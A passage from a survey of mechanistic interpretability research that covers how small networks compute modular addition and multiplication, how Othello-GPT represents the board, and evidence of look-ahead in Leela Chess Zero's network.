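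|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock formula lacks the first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, but is otherwise the same. This factor makes the Pizza weak when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

Take p = 59, a = 20 and b = 50. The right answer is 70 − 59 = 11. At k = 1, a and b are 30 steps apart on a circle of 59, or 183 degrees. Half of that is about 91.5 degrees, so the first factor is only 0.03, and all 59 logits lie between −0.03 and 0.03. At k = 2, the angle doubles to 366 degrees, half of which is 183, and the first factor is about 1.00. The large factor at k = 2 therefore compensates for the small one at k = 1. The same is true of any frequency and its double, because |cos 2x| is close to 1 whenever cos x is close to 0.

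The trained network's three main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44, and for 20 and 50 their first factors work out at 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, with the errors at particular values of a − b. Three circles brought it back to 91.4 per cent. (A footnote gives 99.7 per cent for what look like the same three circles.)

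They proposed two measures for telling Clocks from Pizzas:

- Distance irrelevance compares the correct answers' logits. It is the average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza should score low because its logits depend on a − b.
- Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a logit of slightly changing a's embedding with the effect of slightly changing b's. It is the average cosine similarity of the two effects. A Pizza should score close to 1, because an average treats both inputs alike.

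The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and 0.99, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85 and 0.33. On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

Next, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention were more likely to look like a Clock. The transition from Pizza to Clock was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to reach it. This comparison of Clock and Pizza covers only the minority of networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The others arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

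*The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong and colleagues, refined the account given by Nanda and colleagues. It kept the circles, the frequencies and the final scoring step, and disputed only the claim that such networks always add the angles by multiplying.

### How the middle layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the middle layer on every input and showed that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* for networks with constant attention and p = 59.

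Each middle neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase φ, which shifts its wave along. Leaving aside the distance factor, its output is ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]. Its weight to the logit for c follows another wave, cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is almost exactly double. The phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

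∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The doubled angle comes from the ReLU, which cuts off the bottom half of a cosine wave. The resulting shape contains a wave of twice the frequency, along with other components. The doubled phase in the output weights makes the double-frequency parts add up while the rest cancel. Yip and colleagues compare the layer to approximating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per neuron.

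In their main example, the sum differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also derived an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on any input. The bound is between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. This is loose, but an explanation that missed the mechanism probably wouldn't give any useful bound. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained from different random starts, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, as the explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed this check.

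One result was puzzling. The logits of their main network should have followed the Pizza formula, but the Clock formula fitted them better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. (R² is the share of variance explained.) The cause was a weaker wave in most neurons at twice the main frequency. On that doubled circle, the midpoint of a and b already lies at the angle w(a + b), so no further doubling is necessary. The weaker wave adds a term proportional to

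−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 20 and 50 at k = 1, cos(w(a − b)) is about −1, so the added term supports the right answer where the main term is nearly zero. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these doubled circles and derived the same expression, but they thought the circles contributed little to the predictions. According to Yip and colleagues, the added term makes the logits of a Pizza look like those of a Clock.

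Fitting formulas to logits is a poor way to identify the network's method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either formula explains 81% of the variance in the other's logits. Some overlap is unavoidable because the average of |cos x| is 2/π, which gives a shared variance of 8/π², or about 81%.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

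McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, expected that a network would use the factors of its modulus if it had any, but this turned out to be wrong. The Chinese remainder theorem shows how such a method could work. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. A network could add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then find the one answer that fits both results.

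McCracken and colleagues found frequencies that matched factors of the modulus, but a network often had only one of these, alongside others that matched no factor. Neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved alike, so the researchers loosened the theorem to cover both.

With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. A neuron with this frequency responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which all leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Such a set is called a coset. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers. If the wave equals 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it keeps drifting with each further step of six. McCracken and colleagues call a run of these numbers an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons at each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding up the frequencies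 identifies the one candidate that lies in all of them.

The account comes with a theorem about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it has m frequencies chosen at random, each contributing a cosine of equal size, so that the right answer scores m. For modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

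Five frequencies are enough for a lead of a tenth of the maximum (δ = 0.1) with probability 0.9 when n = 59. A modulus ten times as large needs only about two more. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves, the networks mostly kept their accuracy. Networks trained with modulus 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

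However, simple networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Which frequencies remain seems to depend partly on chance, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that neurons also settle on single frequencies in a generalised version of the task, such as adding pairs of remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5.

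McCracken and colleagues present their account as a common template for the Clock and the Pizza, much as breadth-first search is one algorithm whichever data structure is used for it. This is reasonable as a claim about the template, but it leaves open which method a given network uses to combine a and b. The template is also rather easy to fit, because any wave is positive over about half its cycle, so a ReLU neuron whose input is a wave will respond to an approximate coset almost by definition. The logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets are more informative because they could have turned out otherwise. The account mostly redescribes the earlier ones at a higher level, and part of its appeal is that it also seems to fit networks trained on permutations.

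### The Pizza signature in Clock networks

Much of the same team then disputed the distinction. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that the networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention use the same algorithm.

They looked at the totals that reach the middle neurons before the ReLU. In their model, each total is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

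cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

If the two phases are always equal, the totals for a group of neurons depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Plotting these sums for all pairs gives a disc, which is the Pizza's set of midpoints. If the phases are independent, the totals keep all four quantities separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock would produce a circle, because it has already added the angles.

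For their key comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. The representations in both networks formed discs, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance. In both, the neurons responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a Pizza. The representations formed a torus in a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

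They then examined 703 trained networks of each type and recorded the input pair at which each neuron was most active. On a measure of distance between distributions, where zero means a match, the ordinary-attention and constant-attention networks were between 0.02 and 0.04 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from the networks that received the embeddings side by side.

The paper proves that the Clock cannot occur under its assumptions. This adds little, because its model already rules out multiplication before the middle layer by assuming a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which contains no product. The measurements are much stronger evidence, especially those on the released networks.

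Even so, "the same algorithm" slightly overstates the similarity. Gradient symmetricity still partly separates the two types of network, which are 0.78 apart on the same kind of distance measure, though it misclassifies some individual networks. According to an appendix, some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks do receive a product term, and attention there acts as a weak non-linearity. These networks were also trained on 90 per cent of the pairs, compared with 30 per cent for Nanda and colleagues, and with a far smaller penalty on the weights, so the original network could be closer to a Clock than these are.

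Some of the disagreement comes from measuring neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the inputs to the ReLU. Both can be right about the same neuron, because applying the ReLU to a sum gives a result that contains products. The claim that attention does most of the multiplying is harder to defend, though it may still hold for other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to draw the sum of two pictured numbers, and it reports product terms in a feed-forward layer before the activation function, as expected from a Clock.

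The explanation of the middle layer also covers unequal phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with independent random phases φ₁ and φ₂ will almost certainly add correctly if each neuron's output wave has the phase φ₁ + φ₂. When the two phases are equal, this sum is the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found.

So the geometric study refutes the claim that these two kinds of network contain entirely different circuits. It does not contradict the findings about circles and sums over frequencies, or the interventions that support them. The networks probably share a single family of solutions, in which attention does a little of the multiplying in some networks and none in others, and the ReLU does the rest. Nobody has shown how far this applies to the many networks whose embeddings are not circular.

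### Multiplication in the right order

For multiplication modulo p, analysts for some time found nothing as tidy as the circles. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied a range of modular polynomials and reported that the networks used all the frequencies for multiplication, which suggested a different, messier method. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the mess comes from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

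The powers of a suitable number modulo a prime take every value except 0. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, and subtracting 6 from the sum. The result is 3, the logarithm of 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 does leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Ordering the numbers by their logarithms turns multiplication modulo p into addition modulo p − 1. A wave that is smooth in this order looks like noise when the numbers are in their usual order.

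Nguyen trained a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, leaving out 0. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding, and none of the 512 middle neurons had more than 85 per cent of its activity at a single frequency. When he ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out, at k = 2, 8, 47 and 56, and 496 of the 512 neurons exceeded the 85 per cent threshold. The measurements in the usual order were correct, but they weren't evidence that the network used a more complicated method. He found similarly sparse patterns for ten different primes, and in about 80 per cent of random starts for p = 113, but doesn't describe the other 20 per cent.

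Nguyen knew which reordering to try because mathematicians had worked out the structure of the task long ago. His evidence also comes entirely from patterns in the embedding and the neurons, and he reports no ablation. Deleting frequency 47, the only odd one of his four, would be an easy ablation to interpret. The discrete logarithms of c and 113 − c always differ by 56, and waves with an even frequency have the same value at both. If his account is right, the network without frequency 47 should be unable to distinguish each answer from its negative, and should output 113 − c about as often as c.

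## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Nguyen's multiplication network looked disorderly until he listed the numbers in a different order. Changing the labels similarly made it easier to interpret a network trained on the board game Othello. The first researchers to study it needed a fairly powerful probe to find the colour of every square. A second team labelled the squares differently and could read almost the whole board with the simplest kind of probe.

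Othello has an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change to that colour. A player who cannot trap anything misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games of random but legal play. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. The input doesn't indicate that there is a board, that the squares form a grid, or that there are colours. Training rewards the network for predicting the next move. Since the moves were random, the best possible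 prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so the network is rewarded for following the rules and not for playing well.

A programmer would store the board, update it after each move and search it for legal moves. If the network divides the task the same way, its first subtask is to track which squares are black, white or empty.

The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one on data that excluded every game opening at C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it had not seen in training.

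### Reading and editing the colours

Probes were trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, never got its error rate below 20 per cent. Its error rate on an untrained network was about 27 per cent, so training the network seemed to have added little. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer.

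The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on the untrained network. So although a probe this powerful might work out the board by itself from the list of moves, the trained network must be doing most of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

They also edited the board. For instance, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified a white disc at E6 as black. Editing a single layer was not enough, and in one example the next layer restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at five successive layers.

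For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored the same way. On another 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on these impossible boards are particularly good evidence that the network uses the board to choose its moves, because it cannot have learned from any game which moves follow them.

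### Mine, yours or empty

The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as the current player's (mine), the opponent's (yours) or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly, starting with the input to the first layer (0).

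| Layer | Colour, linear | Colour, nonlinear | Mine/yours/empty, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The figures in the last column probably belong one row further down. Before the first layer, no attention head has brought in the earlier moves, and the colour probes barely beat a guess based on the move number (61.8 per cent). No choice of labels could plausibly raise that to 90.9 per cent. Even with the figures moved down a row, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" beats the nonlinear probe for colour at every depth.

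A disc is "mine" here if it belongs to the player about to move. Two opening moves show why these labels suit a network that has to predict both players' moves. The game starts with black discs at D4 and E5 and white discs at D5 and E4. Black plays D6, which traps the white disc at D5. White replies at E6, which traps the black disc at E5.

| Square | After Black's D6 | White to move | After White's E6 | Black to move |
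|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D6 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E4 | white | mine | white | yours |
| E5 | black | yours | white | yours |
| E6 | empty | empty | white | yours |

White could play E6 because E6 was empty, E5 was "yours" (Black's) and E4 was "mine" (White's). Black can now play F6 because F6 is empty, E6 is "yours" (White's) and D6 is "mine" (Black's). The same rule, "empty, yours, mine", finds legal moves for both players. If the network tracked colours instead, it would need one rule for Black and another for White, and it would have to check whose turn it was to choose between them.

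This also explains why the linear colour probe failed. It gives each activation a fixed weight, but an activation pattern that stands for "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so no fixed weight can be right for both. The nonlinear probe can combine the pattern with whose turn it is. A linear probe can still identify the empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of cases. If it is right by chance on half of the other 47 per cent, its accuracy should be about 76.5 per cent. The accuracy of the linear colour probes stayed close to that figure.

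The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left 0.02. The network therefore uses the directions that the probe reads, which meets the second of the three grades of recovery.

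### How the network gets from moves to a board

A program would apply the moves in order, flipping discs as it went. Othello-GPT cannot work through 60 moves this way, one per layer, because it has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues could explain the easiest part of its method, which is how it identifies empty squares. A square never becomes empty again once somebody plays there, so the network only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. Heads in the first layer copy this information forward from each move. Their output has a cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's direction for "empty", where −1 would mean exactly opposite. After these heads act, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

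Ownership is harder because a disc can change owner many times. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the labels "mine" and "yours". The network also has a direction for squares that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction from a flipped square partly undoes the flip, leaving 0.49 errors in the predicted moves compared with 1.69 without the edit. This suggests the network uses information about flips, but doesn't explain how the network computes which discs to flip.

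From about move 30, the network sometimes has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, the reverse of the order a programmer would expect. This happens more often as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues found much the same result when they required only 90 per cent of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler test may often be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at this stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

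The network seems to rely on local rules for much of its search for legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that asks up to four yes-or-no questions in turn, such as whether a certain square is empty or whether the opponent has just flipped another. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers. Many of these neurons respond when a particular line of squares makes a particular move legal.

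Jennifer Lin and colleagues had found neurons of this sort in 2024 and called the result "a bag of heuristics". One of these neurons, in an early layer, helps update the board. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

To test whether the rules matter, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons that matched the first pattern and compared positions where only that pattern applied with positions where only the second did. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average in the first group and by 0.031 in the second.

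The contrast was clearer for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4, where the move lost over nine-tenths of its probability in 34 per cent of targeted cases and 8 per cent of controls. The neurons evidently do part of what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must support the same prediction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees miss longer rules, as well as circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move without any simple local rule.

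The recovered decomposition therefore keeps the programmer's two main subtasks, tracking the board and finding legal moves. However, the network seems to use hundreds of overlapping special cases for much of what a program would do with one loop over the squares.

### Several sets of rules in one network

If the network's board were tied to the details of one game, training on two games at once should produce two separate boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training networks of the same size on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. They used three variants:

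- One flips only the outermost two trapped discs.
- Another removes trapped discs from the board, and lets players move next to any disc of their own. It also starts from a different position.
- The third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

The mixed networks mostly use one board representation for both games. For either of the variants that change the rules, Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game using probes trained on the other, almost as well as with probes trained on the same game.

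With scrambled names, the two sets of probe directions at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with only 0.68 for random directions. This rotation is a case of the matrix M in the earlier two-layer example. When the network received ordinary moves, rotating its activations at any one layer except the last gave nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game.

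A shared board representation causes a problem when the same moves are legal in two games but produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that handles this for ordinary Othello and the two-disc variant. Neurons in the fourth layer output a signal about the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on.

They tested the circuit on lists of moves that fitted both games. Of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48 per cent went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised this to 68 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. Pushing the next most influential head in the layer had no effect.

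The result was different for the variant that removes discs. Long lists of moves that fit both games are rare there. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 of 20 million random games from the variant would still fit both at move 10. On such lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent. The network apparently represents a second board only when its training data make one useful. All these networks had the same architecture and random seed, so it is too early to say how general this is.

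### Recognising an illegal move

A board describes one moment of a game, while the rules also determine which positions can follow it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules in the original network's activations. They replaced single moves in legal games with three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing a move legal only for the opponent.

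A linear probe on the sixth layer's activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was 78 per cent accurate. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though the network tracks occupied squares well. The probe reads the activations after the move, when the square would be occupied either way, so identifying this violation requires information about the earlier position.

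Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and flags unusually small shifts. It rated a randomly chosen illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 by chance. For illegal moves that trapped no discs, the figure was 76 per cent. Perhaps the activations shift less because there are no discs to flip, but nobody has tested this. Even at its best threshold, the detector would flag 37 per cent of legal moves.

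This is evidence only that the network contains information about legality. Cao and colleagues made no edits to test whether the network uses it. They let the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. Roughly 0.2 per cent of the sampled moves were therefore illegal, compared with 0.01 per cent of top predictions.

### The dispute over world models

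Othello-GPT became a standard example in the argument over whether networks that predict sequences learn a "world model" or only surface statistics. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues have argued that the test for a world model should be whether the network behaves as if it held the true state of the game, not just whether the board can be read from it.

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Someone who always predicts that all seven columns are legal will be right in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping track of anything. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up in one of them.

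Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different positions and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from only one of those positions.

In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board, on which White can play only C4 or E6. A network that compresses the move history into the board position should predict those two moves after either opening and treat the two games alike from then on.

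Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li's original network, trained on random games, and to a second one, which Li's team trained on championship games between people. The original network did well on both tests. The championship network did badly, and when two openings led to the same board, it usually failed to treat them as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the original network still produced almost perfect games, but the championship network failed immediately.

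Vafa and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to the kind of data, since random play takes a network through many more situations than expert play does. The amount of data could also be responsible, because Li's championship collection had only about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones. In Li's original results, the championship network's top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of its squares, so Vafa and colleagues are only roughly right that the older tests had shown the two networks performing similarly.

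The result was starker for a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection 91 per cent of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test. Forcing it to take a random detour at 10 per cent of its turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 8 per cent.

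Kenneth Li and two of his original co-authors defended a definition based on a network's internals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make much the same point as Block: a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly without having anything worth calling a model of the game. For them, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of the world from its activations. They add three conditions to rule out trivial cases:

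- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the state from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no such function could read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it helps to determine some aspect of the output.

Most of Othello-GPT's board meets these conditions, but its record of which squares are empty does not count as learned, because a weighted sum of the input moves already gives that information, as Li's team noted in 2022. Such a sum does not give who owns each disc, and the edits show that the network uses that information. Li and colleagues allow the match to be approximate and accept that the network also uses brittle rules of thumb. *MetaOthello* likewise defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state. Chawla and colleagues say recent work has converged on this definition, but Vafa's group uses the term differently.

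Vafa's group next tested what a network learns easily when it has to do something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, assign every Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network further on a few examples, and see what it predicts for other positions. Repeating this with many random assignments gives two measures:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board),
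distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards).

A network that generalises by board should score high on the first measure and not consistently give different boards the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues report only a weak tendency to generalise by board. The networks tended instead to group positions by their legal next moves.

This method does not depend on how anyone labels the squares, so it avoids the confusion over colours. But it measures what a network does after further training, and provides less evidence about how the original network chose its moves. A bias towards legal moves is unsurprising, because the original score rewarded only legal moves. The last layers turn the board into predictions, and in Li's results the nonlinear probe's error rose from 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer to 4.6 per cent after the eighth.

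The two sides mostly disagree about what the name should imply. There is strong evidence that the network trained on random games uses a board, and it also passes the compression and distinction tests. A readable state does not guarantee the same results in other networks. Li's nonlinear probe could read about 90 per cent of the squares in the championship network, but the network often treated one position as two different ones.

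## Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so it has to work out which discs are on the board. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, receives the whole board, so analysts have searched it for a different subtask, look-ahead. Strong players and conventional chess programs choose a move by working out what could follow it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that Leela's network does this too, within a single pass through its layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) reports the same signs in thousands of puzzles where the right move ranks first in an earlier layer but the network finally chooses another.

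### Training on the results of a search

Leela combines a search with a network that outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

The search explores possible continuations one position at a time. On each round it starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest

Q + cP √(total visits) / (1 + N)

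until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier rounds that followed it, and Q is the average value of the positions found beyond it. The total covers all moves from the same position, and c sets how much weight the policy gets. The network evaluates the new position, and the result updates Q for every move on the path. In a match, the engine finally plays the move with the most visits.

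The training data come from games that the engine plays against itself. The value output learns to predict the result of the game, and the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits. If a search spends 80 of 100 visits on one move, 15 on a second and 5 on a third, the policy's loss is

−(0.80 ln p₁ + 0.15 ln p₂ + 0.05 ln p₃),

where the p's are its own probabilities for the three moves. The loss is 0.82 if it guesses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reaches its minimum of 0.61 when it matches the visits exactly.

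The policy scores well if it predicts in one pass the outcome of a search that ran the network hundreds of times. Looking ahead internally would help, but so would recognising any feature of the board that tends to accompany moves the search visits often.

### Patterns or future moves

Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the policy alone, which is still a strong player. A bot that played the policy moves of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

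A chess network might choose good moves without looking ahead if it has learned enough patterns. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network could learn to recognize such a fork without considering any later move. Alternatively, the network might represent particular future moves and use them to choose the present one.

In an earlier study from 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts, such as king safety and threats, in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method Leela follows. They trained linear probes on its activations, taking the concept definitions from the hand-written scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine. These concepts describe the current board, so finding them would be compatible with either prediction, and the study did not try to decide between the two.

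### Tracing the third move

Jenner and colleagues needed positions where simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed best line for both sides. The player makes the first and third moves in the line, and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and a far smaller network gave each at most 10 per cent. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

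In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Losing the knight makes sense only because it leads to the checkmate. Sacrifices like this are common in the selected puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the second move lands on the same square as the first, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the final lists for the move's starting and ending squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored in the lists for the squares involved, such as h4 for the rook's checkmate.

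They tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for a change that ruined the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the small network, because simple patterns would miss such a change. Then they copied Leela's activations for one square in one layer at a time from the altered board into the original, and measured the damage as the fall in the right move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

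The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent down to 37.

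They then asked how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. When they set to zero only the entry that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect. A drop of 1.5 is large for one of about 1.5 million entries in the network, although the effect was smaller in most puzzles.

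Another ablation affected more of the puzzles. Leela has heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece, including 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, these heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece making that move. In 60 per cent of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same information in heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

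Finally, they trained a probe that starts from the first move's landing square and predicts the third move's landing square. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

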